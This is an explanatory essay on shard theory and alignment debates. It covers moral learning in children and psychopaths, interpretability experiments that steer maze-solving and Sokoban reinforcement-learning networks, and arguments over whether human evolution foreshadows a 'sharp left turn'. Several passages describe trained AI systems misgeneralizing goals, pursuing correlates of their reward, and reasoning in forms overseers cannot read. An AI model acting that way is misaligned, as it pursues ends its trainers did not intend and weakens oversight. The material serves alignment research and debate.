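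Kochanska and Nazan Aksan also found that early moral emotions predicted how far children later made rules their own. That fits the idea that values and moral knowledge develop by turns, with a child's feelings about broken rules helping the child adopt more rules. But none of these studies assigned children to parents at random. A warm mother may pass on genes for an easy temperament as well as rewarding good behaviour, and it is easier to be warm with an agreeable child.

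### Brain damage before and after moral learning

If children learn moral rules and moral motivation through separate processes, damage to the motivational process at any age should leave knowledge of the rules intact. Researchers can roughly test this by studying people with damage to the *ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, a region behind the lower forehead that helps people use emotion in decisions. Adults with this damage often behave irresponsibly and hurtfully but can still explain what they should have done.

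In 1999, Steven Anderson and colleagues described two exceptions, patients aged 20 and 23 who had suffered prefrontal damage before they were sixteen months old. Their basic intellectual abilities were normal, but they lied, stole and showed little remorse, and did not improve with punishment or treatment. Unlike people whose damage occurred in adulthood, they also reasoned poorly about moral problems, mostly in terms of avoiding punishment.

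In 2014, Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues gave simple moral scenarios to a larger group of patients. Those whose damage occurred in childhood were more likely than others to approve of breaking a rule or hurting someone for their own benefit. Patients whose damage occurred in adulthood rejected such acts as often as healthy people did.

The contrast between early and adult damage favours joint development, because a system that only supplied motivation would not be expected to affect moral judgment more when it failed early. A child who feels nothing when others are hurt has less reason to attend to what hurts them, and may never form the concepts that other children form. An adult has already formed those concepts and can keep using them. The pattern is also unusual, since children normally recover better from brain injuries than adults do. *The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral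 Disability*, a review, cites studies in which earlier damage led to milder problems in general thinking but worse problems in social and moral reasoning.

*Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation*, a report on a patient known as B.W., discusses two explanations. The first, which is close to shard theory, is that the region may help a person associate situations with their emotional tone. Other parts of the brain may then store what is learned this way, so someone injured late can draw on years of earlier experience. The second is that distant parts of the brain need a healthy prefrontal cortex to develop normally. In that case, early damage would harm both knowledge and motivation, but this would not show that either contributes to the other.

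The tests also fail to separate knowledge from values. Someone who approves of lying for profit may still know that nearly everyone else condemns it. To show that early damage impairs moral *knowledge*, researchers would have to ask patients to predict other people's judgments as well as give their own. There are also very few such patients, and their families and schools may have reacted to years of bad behaviour in ways that further limited what they learned.

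### Whether psychopaths know right from wrong

Research on psychopathy, a personality disorder that involves shallow emotions, lack of remorse and persistent antisocial behaviour, is ambiguous in the same way. In 1995, James Blair tested whether ten psychopathic offenders and ten other offenders could distinguish moral wrongs, such as hitting someone, from breaches of convention, such as talking in class, which young children can do. Most people say that talking would be acceptable if the teacher allowed it but hitting would not. The psychopaths made hardly any distinction between the two. To Blair's surprise, they treated breaches of convention as wrong even if the teacher allowed them. He thought they might have been trying to look reformed.

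Eyal Aharoni and colleagues removed that incentive in 2012 by telling offenders that exactly half of the acts on their list were moral wrongs, so that calling everything wrong no longer made a good impression. Offenders with high overall psychopathy scores then did as well as the others. According to *Psychopaths and blame*, intelligence explained 54% of the variation in their responses, but those with the most marked emotional symptoms still did worse. The article suggests that an intelligent psychopath can learn which acts are called moral wrongs by noticing how other people use the term. Without such clues, he has to rely on his own judgment, and his lack of feeling affects his answers.

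Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser took the opposing view in their 2010 paper, "Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care". The psychopathic offenders they tested judged a series of moral dilemmas much as other offenders and healthy people did. *Rational, emotional, or both?* cites further support from studies in which psychopathy was associated with a willingness to *choose* a harmful act for a greater good but not with judging the act to be right, as would be expected if psychopaths knew right from wrong but didn't care.

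Recent work suggests that neither view is complete. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review, describes a study in which American online workers with different levels of psychopathy judged dilemmas. Some said whether they found an act acceptable themselves, and others said whether society would. Psychopathy should have been related only to the first kind of answer if it affected only people's personal standards, and equally to both kinds if it affected only their grasp of social standards. The results suggested that it affected both.

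Blair's explanation of psychopathy resembles an account of learning by reinforcement. Most children find a victim's distress unpleasant, so they learn to avoid acts that cause it and to regard those acts as wrong in themselves. A child who is indifferent to distress doesn't learn this, but can still pick up moral words from adults. According to shard theory, reward has never tied her concept of wrongness to her decisions, and the concept is cruder than other children's because she has used it less. Someone who believes that values and knowledge develop separately would say that she was born with a defect in one system and a smaller defect in another. Studying offenders in their thirties cannot settle which came first, so researchers would have to find children who respond weakly to distress before they can talk, and follow what they learn about right and wrong.

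## December 2022: what counts as a shard, and tests in small networks

Researchers can record every reward a small network receives, which they can't do for a child, and they can also save copies of the network during training and alter its parts. In December 2022, Lawrence Chan urged shard theorists to look for shards in such networks, such as those Langosco and colleagues had trained. He thought this would be difficult because the theory had no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for finding an agent's shards, even from a full description of the agent.

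### A definition and a procedure

In their definition, Pope and Turner trace each shard to similar past reinforcement events without saying how similar the events must be. If the family rewards the coffee robot for serving decaf at breakfast, decaf after dinner and tea to guests, the robot might have one shard for serving drinks, one each for decaf and tea, or one for each occasion. Someone who chooses among these groupings after seeing what the robot does can make the theory fit almost any behaviour.

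Chan added that the theory doesn't specify what form bids take, how much weight each shard has, or how the bids combine into an action. How they combine matters because several weak bids can beat a strong one if the agent adds them up, but not if the strongest bid wins.

Chan also could not tell how he would identify shards in himself, and the theory did not match his inner experience. In the AXRP interview, Pope cautioned against relying on such experience, since a person who introspects observes what learning has produced, not the process that produced it. He said that ChatGPT's accounts of how it thinks are often wrong, although even wrong answers are some evidence. This weakens Chan's complaint about inner experience, but it also weakens some of the theory's support, since Turner's example of wanting to see friends more when he is already with them came from observing himself.

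Leon Lang, who studied the theory in a training programme for alignment researchers, split it into separate claims and found that several of them, including Turner's claim about reward, do not depend on shards. He thought the definition led to interesting, falsifiable predictions about people, but he had trouble extracting any that were sensible, falsifiable and not obvious for a network trained by policy gradients. Such training strengthens some computations by construction, and "shard" is then just a name for them.

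Lang also described a stricter version that could fail. On this version, shards are inactive most of the time, run independently of one another, and each adds its own score for every action in the network's last layer:

P(*a*) = exp(Σ *s*ᵢ(*a*)) / Σ exp(Σ *s*ᵢ(*b*))

Here *s*ᵢ(*a*) is the score shard *i* gives to action *a*, and the outer sum in the denominator runs over all the actions *b*. If one shard scores left 2 points higher than right, the formula predicts that removing it will divide the odds of left against right by e², or about 7.4, whatever the other shards' scores are, and a researcher could test this.

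Beren Millidge took shards to be loosely connected subnetworks, each producing some behaviour that had earned reward, and questioned whether networks contain such separable parts. A network might be one big circuit in which every reward slightly changes everything. Or it might use most of its computation to interpret the situation and then pick a single action, so that its parts would compete over the interpretation rather than the action. His evidence was mixed. In a well-studied image-recognition network, detectors for curves feed detectors for fur, which feed detectors for dogs, and the circuits are tightly interwoven. But in language models, researchers had isolated circuits for particular tasks, such as working out which person in a sentence receives something. Almost nobody had looked inside a sizeable network trained by policy gradients.

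Some of the theory's other claims are easier to test. In Chan's summary, shard theorists hold that an agent's values depend heavily on the order of its experiences and that trainers can reliably shape its final values through the rewards they give. Some also hold that the type of network matters little. Chan doubted these claims, partly because of small networks that learn to add numbers around a clock face by turning them into waves. Networks that differed only in their random starting weights settled on different wave frequencies. One type of network used three to five frequencies, while another used up to fifty. Frequencies aren't values, but the starting weights and the type of network may also affect what a network comes to pursue.

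### Explaining a bias and predicting one

Turner insisted that the theory rules things out. People obey cruel orders from an authoritative man in a lab coat, but seeing a dog or a bright blue painting doesn't make them obey such orders. He explains this by shards for deference, which are most active in situations similar to those where deference was rewarded in the past. Under the theory, he wrote, it would be surprising if ordinary people became especially deferential around chihuahuas. Pope and Turner's September essay uses a similar example, an invented claim that people become timid and easier to sell things to when surrounded by tall sunflowers. They conclude that this tendency doesn't exist because they can't think of any past rewards that would have created it.

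How much this supports the theory depends on what its rivals would have predicted:

odds after = odds before × P(result | shard theory) / P(result | rival)

If shard theory and every other theory of human behaviour give a 99% chance that sunflowers don't make people timid, the likelihood ratio is 1, and observing that they don't is no evidence for shard theory over the others. Shard theory also rules out less than it seems to, because nobody has a record of anyone's rewards. If sunflowers did make people timid, a shard theorist could suggest that children learn to give way to things that tower over them.

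Another weakness of the lab coat example is that everyone already knew the result. A prediction would be about how people with known differences in their histories behave. For example, soldiers should defer more to a uniform than hospital staff do, and less to a white coat. But any theory in which people learn whom to obey would predict the same thing, so this result would not support shard theory in particular.

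An experiment with pigeons is hard to explain by reinforcement. In 1969, David and Harriet Williams regularly lit a key for several seconds before giving pigeons food, and the pigeons began to peck the lit key. The experimenters then made each peck turn off the light and cancel the food, but the pigeons kept pecking. They got food only when they held back, so a policy-gradient update should have strengthened holding back. A shard theorist can answer, as with the salt-starved rats, that approaching a signal for food is an innate tendency. That is plausible for pigeons, but shard theorists would then need to state in advance which behaviours the theory covers.

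Lang reports Turner's remark that calling shard theory a "theory" may have been a mistake. Turner later said he had stopped writing about it because he got stuck and burned out before he could get past the basics. People told him that everyone already knew his ideas, or that they had invented them long ago, but they didn't seem to him to understand them. He also felt he was failing to convey many of his intuitions. One critic thought the theory mostly restated machine-learning researchers' default assumption that a network is a set of heuristics. Turner replied that those researchers usually have in mind a collection of shallow statistical rules, whereas he meant heuristics that interlock and gradually build up intelligence. By then he also thought theory mattered less than finding out whether real networks develop several goals that depend on the situation.

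### A mouse that sometimes wants cheese

Turner's group chose one of the maze-solving networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained with PPO. The network has 3.5 million parameters and no memory. At every step it receives an image of the whole maze and moves a mouse, which starts at the bottom left. Reaching the cheese brings a reward of 10 and ends the episode. In training, the cheese was always somewhere in the top-right five-by-five block of squares.

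When the cheese could be anywhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner. In one maze, it came within three squares of the cheese and went on to the corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked at 5,239 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and the corner split at a fork. Three features of a maze predicted whether the mouse would get the cheese with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The mouse was less likely to go for the cheese if the cheese was many steps from the fork, far from the fork in a straight line, or far from the top-right corner.

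To guard against hindsight, members of the group recorded their predictions throughout the project. TurnTrout describes this in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* and invites readers to record their own before seeing the results. A forum post about the project, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, reports how several of the expectations fared. Turner had proposed one behavioural test beforehand, which was whether straight-line distance would matter after allowing for the number of steps, and it did. The group also expected that a fork far from the corner would make the mouse less interested in cheese, because it would resemble the training situations less, but in the full analysis it made the mouse more interested.

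They had also expected the mouse to have a cheese goal and a corner goal, and for a while they treated mazes that didn't fit as exceptions. They later abandoned this view because the mouse often stops short of the corner and in some mazes goes to neither place. The change was honest, but it also shows why Chan wanted a definition of a shard. Without one, researchers can always propose a third shard when two don't explain the mouse's behavior.

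An obvious rival is an agent with two fixed goals, each of which loses value with every step needed to reach it. Such an agent goes for the cheese if

*C* × γ^(steps to cheese) > *K* × γ^(steps to corner)

where *C* and *K* are the worth of the cheese and the corner, and γ (gamma) is a number slightly below 1. Another rival makes no claims about goals. It is just an image-processing network, which passes information between neighbouring parts of the picture and works best on pictures like those it was trained on.

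| Finding | Reasoning from shards | Two fixed goals | Image network in unfamiliar mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| More steps to the cheese, less cheese-seeking | Expected | Expected | Expected |
| Greater straight-line distance to the cheese, less cheese-seeking | Expected | Not expected | Expected |
| Cheese further from the corner, less cheese-seeking | Expected | Not expected | Expected |
| Fork further from the corner, more cheese-seeking | Opposite expected | Expected | Unclear |

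The successful prediction therefore counts against the simple agent with two fixed goals, but not against the account based on image processing. The predicted effect is also the least stable of the three. Mini and colleagues repeated the analysis on thirteen networks, each trained with the cheese in a different-sized block. The number of steps and the distance from the corner had the expected effect in all thirteen. Straight-line distance from the fork had the expected effect in nine, no effect in three and the opposite effect in one.

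### Moving the cheese inside the network

About halfway through the network, its calculations produce 128 grids, or *channels*, with 32,768 numbers in all. Mini and colleagues identified by eye eleven channels in which the high numbers tracked the cheese's position. They then ran the network on one maze but replaced the numbers in these channels with those it had produced for another maze. Across 200 mazes, this changed the mouse's most likely move at the fork 40% of the time when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and 11% when it was in the same place.

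A stricter check gave a weaker result. Averaged over all the open squares of thirty mazes, swapping the eleven channels changed the probabilities of the mouse's moves by 1.26% when the cheese's location was random and by 0.88% when the location was the same. If the channels carried only the cheese's location, the 0.88% figure should have been close to zero. Swapping eleven randomly chosen channels changed the probabilities by about 0.5 to 0.6% in both cases.

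The group also found that it could steer the mouse by raising a single number in one channel, at the spot corresponding to the place where they wanted it to go. Turner tried this before writing down a prediction, so it doesn't count as a forecast. To measure success, the researchers removed the cheese and multiplied the probabilities of the moves along the direct path to each target, then took the root that corrects for the path's length:

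score = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

Editing one channel gave an average score of 0.647, and editing all eleven gave 0.695. These scores should not be read as success rates. If every move on a ten-step path had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would walk straight to the target only about 1.3% of the time (0.647¹⁰), although it could still arrive after a pause or a detour. Targets near the route to the top right were easier to reach. Putting real cheese on a square worked better than any edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese.

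The researchers could also make the mouse mostly ignore the cheese. They recorded the network's activity at the start of a maze with and without cheese, took the difference, and subtracted it at every later step. Adding a similar difference, computed from a maze with a path to the extreme top right, drew the mouse further into that corner. Making both changes at once produced both effects. This is some evidence for Millidge's loosely connected parts, since two edits to one big circuit would probably interfere. But adding the cheese difference did not make the mouse more attracted to the cheese, and subtracting the corner difference did not make it less attracted to the corner, so the parts do not behave like terms in a simple sum.

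Peli Grietzer, a member of the group, suggested that the subtraction might affect whether the network detects cheese in a certain place. Adding to the signal would then do nothing, because the network already detects the cheese. This fits the findings that the subtraction carries over to another maze only if the cheese is in nearly the same place, and that the mouse often behaves as if the cheese were gone. A reader likewise asked why the group described the edited channel as part of the mouse's motivation rather than its belief about where the cheese is.

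The reader's interpretation seems better, and it makes the experiment more useful. Editing the channel changes the mouse's information about where the cheese is. If the mouse changes course to follow the edit, it is pursuing the cheese, at least in that part of the maze. Elsewhere the channels still register the cheese, but the mouse heads for the corner. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a later project on the same network, found channels near the output that indicate which way to go. When the cheese is in its usual region, they point along the path to it, and when it is elsewhere, they often point to the top right.

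In a very thin sense, then, the network has knowledge of where the cheese is and a value for cheese that applies only in some places. Nobody had shown this for the coin in CoinRun. But that knowledge may be no more than detecting a yellow patch in a picture.

The network had no earlier training on prediction, so the channels that track the cheese and the tendency to pursue it both formed in the same run of reinforcement learning. This is consistent with the claim that values and concepts can form from the same events. But Turner's group studied the networks only after training, so the results do not show whether the concept came first. An encoder with a value head, as in Roger's objection, could also have learned both in one run.

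### A planner built by reward

*Sokoban* is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can make a level unsolvable with one bad push. *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019) trained networks on it with a reward of 10 for finishing a level, 1 for each box pushed onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, and −0.01 per step. The networks had no separate world model, but they solved more levels when given extra time before their first move, as a player who plans ahead would.

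In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined a network of this type that they had trained in a similar way on 250 million moves. For each square of the board, they tested whether the network represented the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. A *linear probe*, which adds up the network's internal numbers with fixed weights, predicted both far better than a similar probe given only the board. The predictions for all the squares formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes grew from both ends at once, and the network sometimes dropped one that turned out to be blocked. The predicted routes also became more accurate while the player stood still.

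To test whether the network used these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long path to the solution. They altered the network's activity so that it represented the squares on the short path as ones it would never use, and the start of the long path as its next direction. As a control, they changed the activity by a similar amount in random directions. The table shows how often the network then solved the level by the long path.

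| Layer altered | Player's route | Random control | Box's route | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The network therefore acted on these concepts. Bush and colleagues also saved a copy of the network after every million moves for the first 50 million. The better a copy represented the two concepts, the more extra levels it solved when given time to think, and this time helped reliably only once the concepts were well formed. A more competent player is also more predictable, which alone could raise the probe's score, but the alterations make this unlikely to be the whole explanation.

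This is better evidence than the maze that concepts and decisions form together. Reinforcement learning alone built concepts about the future, and the network's ability to plan with them appeared over the same stretch of training. It also shows that the juice story's division of labour between prediction and reward isn't necessary. This kind of training usually involves learning to forecast reward as well as adjusting the policy, so prediction may still have helped. The copies of the network were a million moves apart, so nobody can tell whether the same updates improved both the concepts and their use or whether the two improved at different times.

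The result is much weaker evidence about values. A concept such as "this box will go left" is part of a plan, and the experiment did not test what the network would pursue if boxes and targets no longer predicted reward. Anyone who thinks that training favours whatever earns reward would have predicted planning in a game where hasty moves can lead to failure. The result better supports those who expect training to produce a single planner with a single goal than it supports shard theorists, because the network searches for a way to finish the whole level. Pope and Turner expect planning to develop from simpler habits. Bush and colleagues found that the ability to improve a plan with extra time arose early in training, but they did not trace which habits, if any, it developed from.

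*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes in more detail how a Sokoban network works. When two routes for a box are equally good, the network picks one through a winner-takes-all mechanism. This resembles bidding, but between two routes to the same target rather than two values with different histories.

### Results that would count against the theory

Any test has to start from the record of training. Before examining a network, researchers would use that record to write down which shards it should have and where each should be active. In the maze, they could train one set of networks with the cheese in the corner first and anywhere later, and another set on the same mazes with the two stages swapped. If both sets ended up with the same values, equally strong, the claim that early reinforcement has a lasting influence on values would be wrong, at least for networks of this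 size.

Experiments could also refute the idea that shards are separate parts of a network. If, in many networks, every edit that weakened the pursuit of cheese also weakened the pursuit of the corner and the ability to avoid walls, Millidge's one big circuit would describe those networks better than shards do.

A reader of the maze results proposed repeating the experiment with DreamerV3, a stronger learning system that trains a world model and uses it to choose its actions. The reader offered even odds that a medium-sized or larger version, trained on the same task, would get the cheese more than 90% of the time. The reader also expected that, at or even below human-level ability, agents would be better described as pursuing one outcome than as having shards. Turner thought a different training process might well produce different behaviour, but expected the mouse's dependence on context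 to survive many slight changes to its training. If that dependence regularly disappeared as agents became more capable, shards would describe an early stage of learning rather than the values of a capable agent.

None of these experiments directly tests whether values must form together with knowledge. To test this, researchers could train one network to predict what happens in mazes, freeze it, and then use reward to train only a small part that chooses actions using the frozen concepts. They could train a second network with reward from the start and compare the two in mazes neither had seen. If both networks pursued the same things in the same places, and were equally likely to keep pursuing them under further training, then learning values and concepts together would make no difference to an agent's values.

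## Spring 2023: whether human evolution is a case of knowing without caring

Natural selection has favoured people who passed on their genes. Biologists have understood this for about a century, but hardly any of them try to have as many descendants as they can. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take this as a warning about AI, because evolution is the only process known to have produced general intelligence. They argue that a trained AI may likewise understand exactly what its training selected for and not pursue it. Pope replied in two essays, published in 2022 and April 2023, that we can learn almost nothing about AI from human evolution.

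*Inclusive genetic fitness* is an organism's success in passing on its genes, counting copies carried by relatives. A simple version is

fitness = ½ × own children + Σ relatedness × extra children a relative has thanks to one's help

A woman who has one child and whose help lets her sister raise two extra children scores ½ + 2 × ¼ = 1, the same as if she had two children of her own and helped no one.

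### From hunger to condoms

Yudkowsky made the argument in a 2022 list of reasons for pessimism about AI. He wrote that training a system hard on an exact, simple criterion does not make it represent that criterion and keep pursuing it in new circumstances. Soares also used human evolution that year to explain the *sharp left turn*, a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its good behaviour does not. Apes eat because they are hungry and mate because it feels good, and they cannot reason about fitness. Humans can, but they did not start eating and mating for the sake of fitness, and they invented condoms, which let them have sex without reproducing.

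In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, also from 2022, Soares imagines an offer to kill someone and use their atoms to build something that spreads their genes as effectively as possible. Anyone who cared about fitness for its own sake would find this wonderful, but most people find it abhorrent. The offer works like swapping the contents of the coffee jars, because it separates fitness from the things that usually come with it, such as pleasure and family life.

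Yudkowsky and Soares used the argument again in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

### What selection changes and what training changes

In *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, Pope objected that evolution never shaped anyone's values directly. It changed genes, which set up reward circuits and learning rules, and each person then learns values from experience. On AXRP he gave the example of ice cream, which people learn to want because their genes make sugar rewarding.

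| | Evolution | A person's learning | AI training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the process changes | Genes | Connections in the brain | Weights in the network |
| What happens to the learner after one step | It dies, and a new one starts over | It continues | It continues |

Pope concludes that once we know a person's reward circuits, learning rules and surroundings, knowing how evolution produced them would not help us predict that person's values. He would rather study how people learn, because researchers can now observe billions of people, each with slightly different circuits and experiences, whereas humans evolved only once, under conditions that nobody can reconstruct in detail. As a rough guide, he gave human learning 60% of the weight when thinking about how training shapes values, evolution 4%, and everything else 36%. He later moved much of that weight to results from machine learning.

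The structural point is sound, but the comparison Pope prefers has a similar gap between knowing and caring. He grants that people do not pursue their own reward. Most would refuse to press a button that gave them maximum reward if it also killed someone they loved. So a person can understand what their own learning process reinforces and not care about it. Pope is optimistic because the resulting values are ordinary. Someone who grew up loving dogs would probably not wipe out dogs if they became enormously powerful.

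### A concept our ancestors lacked

Pope also argues that evolution could not have made people value fitness, however strong the selection. A standard equation for the effect of selection on a trait is

change in average trait = covariance(trait, fitness) / average fitness

No ancestral human had the abstract idea of inclusive fitness, so the degree to which a person valued it was 0 for everyone. This trait therefore had zero covariance with fitness, and selection could not increase it.

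In the shard theorist's version, which Pope got from Turner, a person who never thinks about fitness cannot form a shard around it, even if their descendants will one day understand it. For evolution to instil the value, some mutation would first have to make people think about fitness around the time they received reward. This argument depends partly on Turner's earlier claim that genes cannot easily access learned concepts. An influential 2019 paper on learned optimization had made the related argument that early humans could not infer from what they saw that DNA existed, so genes that made them care about it would have had to supply a whole model of it, whereas a drive to seek food or avoid pain needs only a short description because the senses supply the rest.

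This explains why nobody is born wanting to spread a molecule, but not why people don't try to have as many grandchildren as possible. Our ancestors surely had the concepts of a child and a grandchild, and surviving grandchildren are a good substitute for fitness. Selection could therefore shape desires about them, and as a result most people care a great deal about the children they have, some want more, and few want the maximum. A shard theorist would expect a value like this, strong but one of many. So would Yudkowsky and Soares, who predict that a trained mind will care about various things that correlated with the criterion it was trained on.

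Pope was somewhat reassured that people mostly value things that are easy to form concepts of. A reader replied that he valued philosophy, which even philosophers find obscure, and doing what is right. If there are several competing ideas of what is right, trainers would need a way to ensure an AI learned to value the correct one.

### A billion updates per generation

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, compared how much learning happens at each level. If a brain makes two updates per second and a generation lasts 20 years, the total is

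2 × 20 years in seconds ≈ 1.2 billion updates

Evolution takes one step per generation. According to Pope, animals lose everything they have learned when they die, but people pass some of it on through culture. Even if only one part in 10,000 survives, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. In his view, human abilities grew so suddenly because culture let the results of learning build up, although brains had been learning fast all along.

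Unlike evolution, AI developers don't let a system learn for a billion steps, delete it, and then make one small adjustment to the next. Some researchers have tried training with an inner and an outer loop, and one such method used 10 to 40 times more computation in the inner loop. Others then got about the same performance after removing nearly all of the inner loop's work. Pope concluded that AI training has no comparable store of wasted learning that could suddenly be released.

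His figures compare numbers of steps, not amounts learned. He also counts each generation as a single step, although selection acts on every member of a population at once. The history is doubtful too. *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough*, a reply from October 2023, calls part of it misleading and disputes the claim that animals can pass on information only through their genes. Young songbirds, for instance, learn songs from older birds. Since some culture existed long before humans, its existence alone cannot explain why human abilities grew so quickly.

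Pope used the same difference between levels to explain contraception. Because people born today learn their values in the modern world, he considered ancestral and modern people separate training runs with different data, like two coffee robots trained in different kitchens. A difference between the two robots is not evidence of misgeneralization, though a change in one robot's behaviour after training would be. The usual argument instead treats people as a single system that evolution trained on the savannah and then released into the modern world, where it misbehaved.

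This correction is good, but it does not cover every case. Many women who grew up before the contraceptive pill went on sale in 1960 started taking it as adults, after most of their values had formed. They used it to pursue those values, and this somewhat reduced their fitness.

### Evidence, even if weak

Pope compared learning from evolution with learning from a car company run by insane space clowns, whose cars explode because they have landmines for hubcaps. Other carmakers can ignore its record because they would never make that mistake. To repeat evolution's mistake, he wrote, an AI developer would have to do three things:

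1. Deliberately build an obvious learner inside the system, with a training signal that does not mention human values.
2. Give that learner about a billion times more optimization than the outer process.
3. Let it run without supervision.

The essay won first prize in a contest held by the funder Open Philanthropy, which prompted several replies. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thought the list demanded too much. His *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* argued that an inner learner could cause trouble even if nobody built it deliberately, and that it would only need to be better than the outer process at the relevant tasks, not a billion times stronger. He also argued that supervision might exist and fail. Reproduction does limit culture, in his view, and cultures that were bad at it, such as monastic orders, stayed small in the past, but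 the limit works less well now that culture changes faster than generations do. He added that if the car company had dominated the market with landmines on its wheels, this would be useful information about how far to trust carmakers.

The idea of separate training runs did not reassure Mowshowitz either. If values depend so heavily on the details of each run, and developers keep training more capable systems on new data with new methods, it is hard to be confident about what the next system will value.

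He also argued that "no evidence" cannot be right. If human abilities had grown slowly over millions of years and people consciously devoted themselves to their genetic fitness, he reasoned, we would surely be more confident about AI, so finding the opposite must make us at least slightly less confident. His logic is correct, but the effect may be tiny. Suppose we start with a 50% chance that trained minds usually fail to adopt the criterion that shaped them. If they do usually fail, there is a 99% chance that people would be indifferent to fitness. If they don't, the chance is still 90%, because our ancestors lacked the concept.

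| What we observe | Chance that H is true |
|---|---|
| People are indifferent to fitness | 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.90) ≈ 52% |
| People devote themselves to fitness | 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.10) ≈ 9% |

With these invented numbers, it would have been very surprising to find that humans were devoted to fitness, but finding that they are indifferent to it changes very little. Mowshowitz is right that evolution is evidence, but Pope can still give it very little weight. They disagree about the 90%, which depends on whether Pope has correctly identified why evolution failed to make humans care about fitness.

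Pope allowed that AI abilities could rise quickly if AI systems did AI research or gathered their own training data. He expected a smaller jump than the one in human abilities, and thought researchers could study both processes in advance. Mowshowitz replied that these processes closely resemble people working out how to teach others and preparing lessons for their children, which is how culture sped up the growth of human abilities in Pope's own account.

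A reader of the essay later asked whether a model that reasons at length before answering, and is rewarded only for the answer, comes close to meeting Pope's three conditions. Another reader saw two differences from evolution. Trainers can reward or penalize the reasoning itself, whereas evolution could not act on what an animal thought. The model also does not start over after each problem, so it keeps whatever it has learned about human values. The same reader expected developers to move away from models that reason in readable language, which would weaken the first difference.

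### Byrnes's designer

Steven Byrnes agrees with Pope that training an AI resembles learning within a lifetime more than it resembles evolution, but he does not share Pope's conclusion. In *Sharp left turn discourse*, from January 2025, he replaces evolution with a fictional designer, a demigod named Ev who works on the savannah 100,000 years ago and wants to create humans with high genetic fitness.

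Ev has to give her humans a learning algorithm and a set of rewards. She might reward sweet food and punish injury, because these were sensible guides to fitness at the time. Her humans would then learn to care about food, safety and one another, and their descendants would use artificial sweeteners and contraceptives. Ev is like an AI developer who writes a reward function and lets the system learn, so the story avoids Pope's objection about the two levels. Byrnes finds it plausible that an AI would come to care about odd correlates of its reward, at least if it is the kind he expects, which learns from reward much as a brain does.

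Byrnes's story is a better comparison than evolution, but it is invented, so it cannot count as a second observed case. Ev also leaves after choosing the rewards, whereas a developer could watch the humans grow up and change the rewards as soon as the humans started to go wrong.

Byrnes also doubts that the good behaviour of today's language models settles the matter. In his view, they can build on their own discoveries only within a limited amount of text, or when developers train them further, and this training partly anchors them to existing human knowledge. A future system's learning might be open-ended and continuous. If someone trained such a system from scratch with a new algorithm, the good behaviour of earlier models might not carry over to it.

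### Whether evolution failed at all

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, from October 2023, the AI researcher Jacob Cannell argues that evolution succeeded in aligning humans with reproduction. He scores a species by how many copies of its genes exist, and by his estimate humans score more than 10,000 times higher than a typical species of great ape. If intelligence usually made a species' goals diverge from reproduction, he would expect to find traces of species that became intelligent and then died out, such as the ruins of cities built by elephants. He also notes that some people consciously pursue something like fitness, as aristocrats did when they worried about their bloodlines. He argues that genes for this attitude would spread if other drives stopped leading people to reproduce.

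Critics answered that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, which need not increase the total number of offspring. Suppose carriers of a gene always have 5% more children than other members of their species, but the gene also harms everyone, and when the whole population carries it, everyone has 20% fewer children than they otherwise would. The 5% advantage spreads the gene to the whole population. Each individual then has 1.05 × 0.8 = 0.84 times as many children as before the gene appeared, so selection has reduced the number of offspring by 16%.

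Cannell replied that selection between groups counteracts such genes, and that humans are a success by any reasonable measure. One critic thought this made failure impossible by definition, because any extreme result of a search can be declared its goal afterward. The critics have the better account of selection, but Cannell is partly right about outcomes. A process can do very well by some measure without producing anyone who cares about it.

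For AI, however, we would want to know whether the success will last. Birth rates have fallen below replacement level in many rich countries. One of Cannell's defenders expected groups with more children to take over, but another participant thought culture now changes too fast for genes to keep up. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between a believer in the comparison with evolution and a sceptic, the believer adds that people who could store their minds in a better format would see no reason to keep DNA. Humans may therefore have succeeded so far partly because they cannot yet get what they want without copying their genes.

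Kaj Sotala, a writer on AI and psychology, denied that fitness was ever the target. In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength*, he describes breeding moths for a pale colour. Out of 100 moths, he lets all 36 with two pale genes breed, 36 of the 48 with one, and 8 of the 16 with none. If each breeding moth contributes 100 sex cells, then

pale gene: 5,400 copies / 120 copies = 45  dark gene: 2,600 copies / 80 copies = 32.5

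These numbers, the fitness of each gene, measure how strongly the breeder's choices favoured pale moths, but the breeder wanted pale moths, not high fitness. In nature, the trait that selection favours also keeps changing. English peppered moths became darker when soot blackened the cities and paler again when the air improved.

Sotala argues that people still want the mixture of things that selection made them want, including sex, children and the wellbeing of those children. On this reading, contraception did not suddenly change what people want, because they have always limited the size of their families. Foragers have fewer children than farmers because children are a burden to foragers but a help to farmers. An AI that trainers consistently selected for one thing might keep wanting it even more reliably than people have kept wanting what selection gave them.

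A detailed reply to *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength* accepted most of the biology and agreed that calling fitness the objective is sloppy, but still defended natural selection as a reasonable analogy. According to the reply, the argument requires only that people's old drives led to offspring more reliably in the past than they do now, not that people acquired new drives. Sotala answered that he had written mainly for people who believed a stronger version of the argument.

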